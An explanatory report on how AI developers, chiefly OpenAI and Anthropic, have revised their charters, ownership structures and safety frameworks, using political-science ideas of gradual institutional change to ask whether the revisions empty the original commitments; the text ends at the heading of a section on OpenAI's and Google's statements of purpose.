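# How AI Developers Have Revised Their Founding Charters and Safety Commitments, and Whether the Revisions Empty Them

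## The documents, who can change them, and what it means to empty a rule

AI developers have written rules for themselves almost from the start. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and kept the nonprofit in charge when it later set up a business to raise money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose part of its board. In September 2023 Anthropic also published the first safety framework, a policy setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since published their own.

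The developers have since revised these documents, some of them many times. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), went from version 1.0 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in under three years. Some critics think such changes slowly empty the rules, because each revision is valid and explicable but together they allow what the rules prevented. Another reading is that companies are learning, competing, obeying new laws or raising the capital they need. This report calls what the critics allege *hollowing*, a change that keeps a rule's name and form but allows what the rule prevented. Hollowing is *legalistic* when a company does it through valid procedures and published texts and never openly breaks the rule.

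Whether a change empties a rule depends a good deal on where the rule was written down. The same words may appear in a certificate of incorporation and on a web page, but a developer can delete them from the web page in an afternoon.

### Four kinds of document

A company's certificate of incorporation, often called its charter, is a legal document filed with a US state, and it binds the company and its directors. (The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is instead a published statement of principles.) Under the general law of Delaware, where OpenAI's company is incorporated, the directors propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. OpenAI added a further restriction in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The California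 Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not object to the change, sets out the terms. The company needs prior written approval from OpenAI's nonprofit to amend the article stating its mission, to sell its material assets, or to change its charter in ways that single out the nonprofit's special shares for worse treatment.

Those special shares, called Class N, carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the nonprofit holds them. Its power to choose directors therefore doesn't depend on its share of the company's value, which OpenAI's *Our structure* puts at 26 percent. Fortune (2026) described the nonprofit as having ceded 74 percent of control, but that figure matches the share of value held by others.

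How well the nonprofit's power to approve amendments protects the charter depends on who sits on its board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that every member of the nonprofit's board but one also sat on the company's board. So when the company asks the nonprofit to approve an amendment, nearly the same people decide for both, though they owe different duties on each board. The nonprofit's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares altogether. Shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose, and a state attorney general supervises the charity. Members of the public, whom the purpose is meant to benefit, cannot sue over that duty.

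Statements of purpose are the most easily changed of the four, because their force depends entirely on where a company puts them. A mission written into a certificate of incorporation legally binds the directors, but in an annual tax return it is only a description, which the officers who file the return can reword the following year without a shareholder vote. Fortune counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement across nine such filings. Management can rewrite a mission on a website at any time, and outsiders can do little except complain unless a contract or statute makes the words binding. The California agreement does this in part by requiring the company's mission to match the nonprofit's and requiring the company to publish the OpenAI Charter.

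A safety framework binds the developer that wrote it in the way a public resolution binds the person who makes it. The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) set out how the company would amend it. A staff team that wanted a change wrote up the case, including the evidence against it. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the case and passed it to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive named. Leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster". Anthropic's first policy set a higher bar by requiring the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation is weaker than a consent requirement, but it brings in people who gain nothing from a looser rule.

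Both companies presented their frameworks as open to revision. OpenAI called its own "a living document", and Anthropic holds that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A long changelog is therefore poor evidence that the rules have been emptied. Enforcement falls mostly to the company itself. Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to view the 2026 version favourably, still concluded that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" on most of what matters.

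Someone other than the developer holds part of the power to amend external agreements and laws. The California agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. This notice doesn't give the state a veto, but it does give it time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and to go to court if it sees grounds.

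The agreement also lets a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of a model even when the safety framework's thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter chairs the committee and is the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. The reasons for the requests are not public.

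Only a legislature can amend a statute, and the state enforces it. But statutes in this field rely on documents that the developers write. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and a developer may have more than one. OpenAI has its voluntary Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a separate and narrower Frontier Governance Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties for breaching the narrower framework, not the voluntary one. Anthropic also has a separate document for its statutory duties. Readers therefore have to check whether a promise made in one document also appears in the one the state can enforce.

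| Document | Whom it binds | Who can amend it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate charter and ownership structure | The company and its directors | Directors and shareholders; at OpenAI, also the nonprofit for key clauses | Shareholders; an attorney general where a charity is involved |
| Statement of purpose | Nobody, unless a charter, contract or law repeats it | Management or the board | Nobody, unless a charter, contract or law repeats it |
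| Safety framework | The developer that wrote it | The developer's leadership or board | The developer's own officers and board; the state, where a statute applies |
| External agreement or law | The parties, or every developer the law covers | Both parties in writing, or a legislature | Courts and public authorities |

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls the reasoning behind it. A company adopts a policy that training a model with capability X is unsafe unless risk mitigation Y is in place. He calls this a forcing function, because a company that expects to reach X and does not want to stop there has a reason to build Y early.

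OpenAI's 2023 framework applies this mechanism, for example, to models that help people break into computer systems. OpenAI said it would first test the capabilities of a version of the model tuned for this misuse, with no safeguards switched on, to see the worst known case. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

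The company then compares the results with a threshold. The 2023 framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model counted as high in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools but no human help, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and build working demonstrations of how to exploit them. It also counted as high if, given a detailed strategy, it could carry out such an operation from start to finish.

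A high score calls for safeguards. OpenAI would harden its security so that nobody could steal the model, and could add measures such as refusals or access for trusted users only. It would then run the tests again with the safeguards on, which gives a second score. Write *r* for that second score. The decision rule is short:

- OpenAI may deploy the model only if *r* is medium or lower.
- OpenAI may develop the model further only if *r* is high or lower.

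If a model scores high without safeguards and medium with them, OpenAI can release it. If it still scores high with safeguards, it must stay inside the company, though researchers may continue improving it. If that score is critical, they may only do work that makes the model safer. Each category of danger counts separately, so a good result in biology does not make up for a bad one in cybersecurity.

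A developer could loosen this rule in four ways. It could test less often or with weaker methods, move the line between medium and high, or require fewer safeguards at a given level. It could also leave all of those unchanged and replace "may deploy only if" with "will consider whether". Each of these changes can leave the title page and most of the text as they were.

A conditional rule can also leave out the safeguards it is supposed to trigger. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it put off specifying the safeguards for Critical models until a later update. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold and required stronger safeguards. *Not For Private Gain* pointed out that the update had not appeared when OpenAI made the designation. OpenAI had a test and a threshold, but it was still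 working out the required safeguards when it already had the model.

### Where the idea of hollowing comes from

Scholars who suspect that a series of lawful changes can defeat a rule's purpose have written mostly about elected governments. The political scientist Javier Corrales used "autocratic legalism" to describe how Hugo Chávez governed Venezuela by using, abusing and declining to use the law. Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, extended the term to leaders who win an election and then use constitutional and legal change to remove the limits on their power.

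Her main example is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote, and the constitution allowed amendment by a single two-thirds vote. The government could therefore lawfully change any rule, and it wrote a new constitution. It also enlarged the Constitutional Court, which gave the party control of the court. At the same time, it let the court hear complaints from individuals, which could well have required more judges. Critics could not agree whether the government had captured the court or helped it.

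Scheppele explains the difficulty by separating legalism from constitutionalism. A law satisfies legalism if the legislature followed the proper steps in enacting it, whatever its content. It satisfies constitutionalism only if it also respects the principles the constitution exists to protect. The autocrats she describes carefully meet the first standard so that people will assume they have met the second. They "repurpose rather than abolish" the institutions they inherit. They also defend each new rule by pointing to a respectable democracy that has the same one, while leaving out the companion rules that keep it harmless there. A developer that defends a clause because a rival's policy contains it may likewise be leaving out the rules that keep the clause harmless in that policy.

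Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, describes what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves one at a time, through referendums, legislatures and courts. In Turkey, a single referendum in 2010 carried some two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Each step shifts control of a decision towards the person whom the old rule restrained. Bermeo also reports that the old order in Turkey had real faults and that even critics saw a democratising side to some of the reforms, so a change can have a good reason behind it and still shift control in this way.

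Small steps also have a tactical advantage, because no single step seems worth a fight. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) studied sixteen cases and found that gradual abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition.

Huq and Ginsburg's *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018) gives the most exact definition. It distinguishes a sudden collapse, such as a coup, from "constitutional retrogression", a series of piecemeal changes that add up to substantial decay, though each may be harmless or even defensible on its own. The label applies only if competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law all deteriorate at roughly the same time, so one can only judge retrogression by looking at the whole system.

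A definition like that would be dangerous if it applied to everything, and the two authors test it on a hard case, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Roosevelt broke the unwritten two-term limit and tried to pack the Supreme Court, which they count as a low point for the rule of law. Even so, they conclude that the New Deal was not retrogression, because elections stayed competitive and speech stayed free. Large, contested, self-serving changes can therefore accumulate without amounting to retrogression. An equivalent test for an AI developer would be whether its structure, stated purpose and safety framework weakened together, or whether one weakened while the others did not.

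This work applies only in part here. Scheppele writes about deliberate deception, which the definition of hollowing used here does not require. In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, a later post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, she also cautions that it would be surprising if all failing democracies failed by the same legal tricks. Companies also differ from states. A government that evades its constitution escapes a law it had no right to waive, and it holds coercive power over people who cannot easily leave. A company that revises its own voluntary policy uses a power it reserved from the start, so any grievance belongs to those who relied on the policy.

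### Four ways to change a rule

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen offer a more neutral vocabulary. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, sort changes by what happens to the old rule and whether a new one appears. An invented clause makes the differences easier to see. Imagine a developer called Halden, whose safety framework contains this sentence:

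> Halden will not release a model at the High cyber threshold until an outside laboratory confirms that its safeguards block at least 95 of 100 test attacks.

*Displacement* replaces the old rule with a new one. Halden deletes the sentence and instead promises to watch for misuse after release. This is the most visible kind of change, and it counts as hollowing only if the new text takes over the old one's title and standing.

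*Layering* attaches new rules to the old one. Halden keeps every word of its rule and adds "unless another developer has already released a comparable model". Mahoney and Thelen's example is a school system that adds vouchers while leaving neighbourhood schools formally untouched, though over time the vouchers can undermine those schools.

*Drift* occurs when conditions change and those in charge choose not to update the rule. In Japan, the ruling Liberal Democrats left parliamentary seats where they were while voters moved to the cities, which gave rural votes more weight. Halden drifts if the laboratory keeps using the same hundred attacks for years while real attackers get better.

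In *conversion*, the text also stays the same, but someone exploits an ambiguity to put it to a new use. The YMCA, for example, changed over several decades from a mainly religious mission into a broad community organisation. Halden would convert its clause by deciding that a paid "preview" for fifty thousand customers is not a "release".

Comparing the old and new texts will reveal displacement and layering, but one can find drift and conversion only by looking at what the company did.

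Mahoney and Thelen also roughly predict which kind of change to expect, based on how easily defenders of the old rule can block changes and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. When defenders have strong power to block changes, a precise rule favours layering and a loose one favours drift. When that power is weak, people who want change can replace a precise rule outright and convert a loose one. The theory comes from states and public programmes and may not apply to companies. If it does, we would expect open replacement and reinterpretation of safety frameworks, which leadership or the board can amend. We would expect additions and neglect in corporate charters, where changes require a nonprofit's approval and notice to an attorney general.

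The two say explicitly that an institution can be emptied without anyone intending it, sometimes as a by-product of struggles over something else. Emptying an institution is also not always a loss. Their opening example is the British House of Lords, which kept its name through the twentieth century while successive governments cut its powers and changed its membership, and few democrats would want the old chamber back. Showing that a developer has emptied a rule therefore establishes that the rule no longer stops what it once stopped, but doesn't settle whether it should.

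### Five questions to ask of a revision

The same questions can be put to every change, whichever document it concerns:

1. Is there a case the old text forbade and the new one allows?
2. Did the decision move towards those the rule constrained?
3. Did the change come just before the rule would have bound?
4. Did the company announce the change and give reasons?
5. Did it put anything of equal force in the rule's place that outsiders can check?

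A revision hollows a rule when it permits something the rule used to forbid and puts nothing of equal force in place of the lost protection. Who now makes the decision, when the change came and how the company explained it are evidence about why it happened, and they can point in different directions. Openness is weaker evidence than one might expect, since Orbán also published his constitution.

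Return to Halden. On March 2 the outside laboratory reports that the safeguards on a new model block 88 of 100 attacks. On March 9 Halden publishes a revised framework, in which the sentence reads:

> Halden will not release a model at the High cyber threshold until its chief executive has considered an outside laboratory's findings and is satisfied that its safeguards are adequate.

An accompanying post explains that some of the test attacks were unrealistic and promises a quarterly public report on misuse. Halden releases the model on March 16.

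The old text would have forbidden releasing the model Halden has just released, because 88 is less than 95, but the new text allows it because the chief executive was satisfied. The decision has moved from an outside laboratory, which now only advises, to the chief executive, who has perhaps the most to gain from a release.

The timing looks bad, since the change came a week after the failed test and a week before the release. But it is not conclusive, because people often discover a test's flaws by running it. It helps to compare Halden's stated reason with what it did. Suppose eight of the twelve attacks that got through really were unrealistic. Halden could have asked the laboratory to remove them. The test would then have shown 88 of 92 attacks blocked, or 95.7 percent, and the old rule would have allowed the release with the laboratory still in charge. The complaint about eight attacks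 justified correcting the test, but Halden used it to change who decides.

Only the quarterly report is left. Outsiders can read it and may learn something new from it, but it comes out after the release and cannot stop one, so it is weaker than the old clause. Halden emptied the rule even though it followed its own procedure, published the new text, and gave a reason that was partly true.

Suppose instead that Halden had lowered the bar from 95 to 90 percent a full year before any of its models came near the threshold, and had the laboratory switch to a larger and harder set of attacks that other researchers could inspect. A model that narrowly failed the old test might pass the new one, so the revision could still permit some cases the old rule prohibited. But the laboratory would still make the decision, no release would be waiting on the result, and outsiders could check whether 90 percent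 on the harder set protects people at least as well as 95 percent did on the easier one. If it does, Halden would have lowered the number without emptying the rule.

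## OpenAI's change from a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, in 2019 set up a business that capped investors' profits, and in October 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation. An earlier plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but OpenAI withdrew that part about four months later. This section follows the profit cap and the nonprofit's control separately because their outcomes differed.

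### A nonprofit with a business inside it

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot pay out profits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in the first years. He received no shares. The directors owed their duty only to the charitable mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

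By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and few donors give on that scale. They created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money, and called it a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a multiple of what they had put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their stake, so a firm that put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round.

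The nonprofit kept control of the partnership. Only a minority of its board members could hold a financial stake at once, and those members could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts to investors and staff. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the OpenAI Charter came before their returns, even if they lost some or all of their money.

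This was already a large change, because the 2015 form forbade private profit and the 2019 form allowed a great deal of it. But OpenAI announced the change, gave a plausible reason and replaced the prohibition with a numerical cap. The machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) still asked, in the blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, what would prevent "further slides to for-profitness" and how anyone could know that the cap would not later rise from 100 to 1,000.

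The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap on investors' returns by 20 percent a year from 2025. In 2019 OpenAI had said it expected the caps to be lower in later funding rounds as the risk to investors fell. At 20 percent a year, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 1,000 times after thirteen increases, in the late 2030s. Even before then, an investment would have to grow by more than 20 percent a year to catch up with the cap, so a patient investor in a company with steadier growth might never reach it.

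OpenAI could still truthfully call itself a capped-profit company, even though much of the limit was gone. The rising cap therefore fits the definition of hollowing more closely than any other step in this history. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other steps, though, because outsiders had only a magazine's report of the new rule and no published text to compare with the old one.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its withdrawal

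In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to go much further and turn the partnership into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware Attorney General, opened a review on October 9 after news of the plan, and OpenAI published an outline in December. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend the money from them on charitable work in fields such as health, education and science, while the company ran the business. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than it had foreseen, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares.

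This plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business and removed the cap on investors' returns. Directors, who had been required to put the mission first, would have had to weigh it against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept its name and mission and might have become one of the richest charities in the world, but it would have had no power to decide how OpenAI built or released its models.

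Opponents objected mainly to the nonprofit losing control of the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their view that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. The same month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge. The signatories included former OpenAI staff, law professors and AI researchers. They argued that a fair price for control would not solve the problem, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that a powerful technology turned out well, and money would not let it direct the company building that technology.

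On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company had listened to the two offices and to civic leaders.

OpenAI kept the rest of the plan. Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Now that there were many strong competitors, he thought it simpler to give everyone ordinary stock.

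Altman's argument has some merit. If one company captured most of the wealth from AI, a cap on its investors' returns would determine who received an enormous amount of money. If a dozen companies compete, each earns less and the cap seldom matters. But then the cap also costs investors little, so his argument better explains why the public might no longer need it than why investors wanted it removed. Investors may have disliked the cap's complexity, which makes shares harder to price and sell, and they may also have expected the cap to limit their returns after all.

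### The terms of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalization, exchanging capped interests for ordinary shares. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

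The Foundation received 26 percent of the company. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also pledged $25 billion for health and AI safety. New share issues have since diluted the early holders' stakes, and by late 2026 the Foundation had about 22.5 percent and Microsoft about 23.3 percent.

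OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI described the additional shares as significant but did not say how many.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Recapitalization, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
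| Limit on investors' returns | A negotiated cap, 100 times for the first round | None | None |
| What the nonprofit receives | Everything above the caps | An unsettled number of shares | 26 percent of the shares, and a warrant |
| Directors' duties | The mission ahead of investors | The mission weighed against shareholders' interests | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise weighed against shareholders' interests |

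The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but both states' documents describe only its power to appoint as "sole", which leaves open whether anyone else could also remove a director. The company needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for certain shares it issues when it buys other businesses.

The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security. The rule is unusually strict for a company with outside investors, and management cannot quietly drop it because it is in the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats it as the most important of the twenty concessions the attorneys general won.

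Neither state's terms define a safety question, so much depends on how a decision is classified. Suppose a rival is about to launch a new model, and OpenAI's directors must choose between releasing their own in March and testing it until June. If they treat this as a safety decision, they must ignore the sales they would lose by waiting, but they can consider those sales if they treat it as a product decision with some safety risk.

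The duty is also narrower than the one it replaced. In 2019 the mission came before investors' returns in every kind of decision. The directors can now weigh the mission against returns when they set prices, choose which customers to serve, or decide how widely to share a valuable system that poses no particular danger. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and these decisions strongly affect who benefits.

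The safety committee's power to halt a release also has some support. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the state that contract and any material changes to it. It must also notify the state before it materially changes the committee's authority, although the agreement does not specify how many days' notice it must give. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever information its directors regularly receive.

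The 21-day notice period for larger changes also applies if either organisation wants to move its headquarters out of California. The period starts only when the state has all the material facts. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. It must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

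The terms do less to make the Foundation's and the company's boards independent of each other. OpenAI had one year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only one. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief helps provide. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board judges whether they have other ties that could compromise them.

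Even so, the new arrangement is stronger than the old one in some respects. In 2019 the nonprofit's control depended on its partnership documents and its directors' willingness to use that control. Two attorneys general now hold written commitments from OpenAI, including a signed agreement that a California court can enforce.

### Illustration: the nonprofit's share with and without the cap

A simple calculation shows what removing the cap could cost the nonprofit. Assume that investors and employees with capped claims could together receive at most $300 billion, since OpenAI has not published the full set of caps. Let *V* be all the money the business ever pays out to its owners.

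Under the old rule, the capped claims come first and the nonprofit gets everything above $300 billion, or *V* − 300, where *V* is the total value in billions of dollars. Under the new rule, it gets 26 percent of that total, or 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* − 300 = 0.26*V*, which gives *V* = 300 / 0.74, or about $405 billion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
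|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new rule gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does only fairly well, because the Foundation shares in the first dollar of profit, but the old rule gives it far more if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind. Nobody knew in 2025 which would happen, so a fair comparison has to weight each outcome by its probability. If the business were equally likely to pay out $100 billion or $1 trillion, the nonprofit could expect an average of $350 billion under the cap and $143 billion without it. If the better outcome were only $400 billion, the new rule would have the higher average, at $65 billion compared with $50 billion under the cap.

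The warrant could narrow the gap, but only after a tenfold rise in OpenAI's share price. Investors valued the company at about $500 billion at the time of the recapitalization, so such a rise would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. Between $405 billion and $5 trillion, the Foundation would do worse than under the fixed cap, and the warrant would give it nothing. To match the fixed cap at $5 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26 to 94 percent.

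The real cap terms could change the answer much more. If all the capped claims had grown by 20 percent a year, the rate The Economist reported, $300 billion of claims would have become about $746 billion after five increases. If OpenAI then paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $254 billion under the old rule, slightly less than the $260 billion it would get as a 26 percent shareholder. Each new investor also added another capped claim ahead of the nonprofit under the old rule, and dilutes the Foundation's stake under the new one. With its late-2026 stake of 22.5 percent, the Foundation would get $225 billion of the $1 trillion.

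How much the nonprofit gave up in October 2025 therefore depends largely on how far OpenAI had already loosened the cap. If the cap was still close to its 2019 form, the nonprofit may have given up most of the wealth from a very successful OpenAI. It gave up less if the reported increases applied widely, because the limit on returns was already rising.

The timing also counts somewhat against OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026. Ignoring dilution, an investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than about $8.5 billion would by then have gained more than a hundredfold on paper. The caps applied to actual payouts, which could have been many years away, but OpenAI removed them at about the time its earliest investors had reason to start thinking about them.

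### The Musk lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. In November 2024 he asked the court to stop the planned restructuring, partly because OpenAI lacked approval from the two attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that the recapitalization it carried out was "substantially different" from the plan Musk had tried to block.

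In spring 2026, the jury considered Musk's claims that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk asked the court to award hundreds of billions of dollars in damages to OpenAI's charity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also sought Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. The Decoder (2026) reported that they also argued OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

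On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped it do so, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

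Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. The verdict is therefore a real legal victory for OpenAI, but it does not establish whether the restructuring was faithful to the charity's purpose.

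The case also shows why gradual change is hard to challenge in court. Musk failed to stop the restructuring before it happened, and his complaints about earlier years reached a jury but had been filed too late. The first small step may do little harm that a plaintiff can point to, and by the time it is clear where the steps are leading, it may be too late to sue over the early ones.

### The delayed stock listing

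The recapitalization gave OpenAI ordinary shares that it could sell to the public. The company filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026). In September it ruled out listing that year and gave safety as a reason (*OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, The National, 2026). Altman also said in an interview that the company would not rush (*OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada, 2026).

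By December OpenAI was also having trouble raising money. It now expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It had raised about $11 billion by then, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

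A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its special shares would still let it appoint directors. But it would bring in many new owners who, unlike the investors of 2019, had never agreed to put the Charter ahead of their returns. On every question outside safety and security, the law now lets the directors consider shareholders' interests, and the new owners would put pressure on them.

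### Whether OpenAI needed the change, and who controls the company now

OpenAI did need capital. It was losing billions of dollars a year, and its trouble raising money in late 2026, after the caps were gone, suggests that fundraising would have been harder with them in place. Critics can point out that OpenAI had raised billions from Microsoft and others under the capped structure, but investors in the later rounds made part of their money conditional on a conversion, so those rounds are weak evidence that the caps could have lasted.

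OpenAI's need for money doesn't determine how much the nonprofit should have received for giving up all returns above the caps. A charity may sell something valuable to keep its work going, but its directors ought to get a good price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms, and California's agreement not to object depended on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. These checks count in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the full cap terms and the size of the warrant.

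Critics of the old structure were also right that it was complicated. OpenAI had negotiated different caps with different investors, and later changes made returns even harder to calculate. But OpenAI could have simplified the structure without removing every limit, by setting a single cap for all investors or giving the nonprofit a share that rose in stages as the company grew. The warrant is a small step toward such a rising share, so the company evidently did not think this feature would drive investors away.

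On control, OpenAI's defenders can say that the system worked. The company proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight, two public officials objected, and the nonprofit kept its power with new legal protections. Bonta told Fortune that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though it still thought the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. Critics can answer that OpenAI deserves little credit for a protection it tried to remove, which may be a fair judgement of the company's motives but does not make the protection weaker.

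A more serious objection is that the nonprofit may not use its power. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. This overstates the point, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that the nonprofit had the legal power to overrule the business but could do little with it when the staff and investors the business relied on were ready to leave.

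Kolter's testimony that the safety committee twice asked for a delay is more encouraging, since it suggests that part of the nonprofit sometimes acts as a check. The committee is also better placed to do this than the 2023 board was, because it can hold back one model without dismissing the chief executive. But because the two boards overlap, most of the Foundation's directors would have to enforce the charity's interests against decisions they had helped make.

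The nonprofit still has legal control of the business, but the business's duty to the mission is now narrower, and the practical strength of that control is uncertain. OpenAI openly dropped the profit cap along with the "capped-profit" name, so it did not keep the commitment in name while emptying it. But the effect on the old protection was the same, because investors may now earn without limit, and the nonprofit's 26 percent stake and warrant do not replace what a firm cap would have given it if OpenAI became very successful. The attorneys general could have made a cap a condition, as they did with control of the board, but chose not to.

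## Changes to statements of purpose at OpenAI and Google

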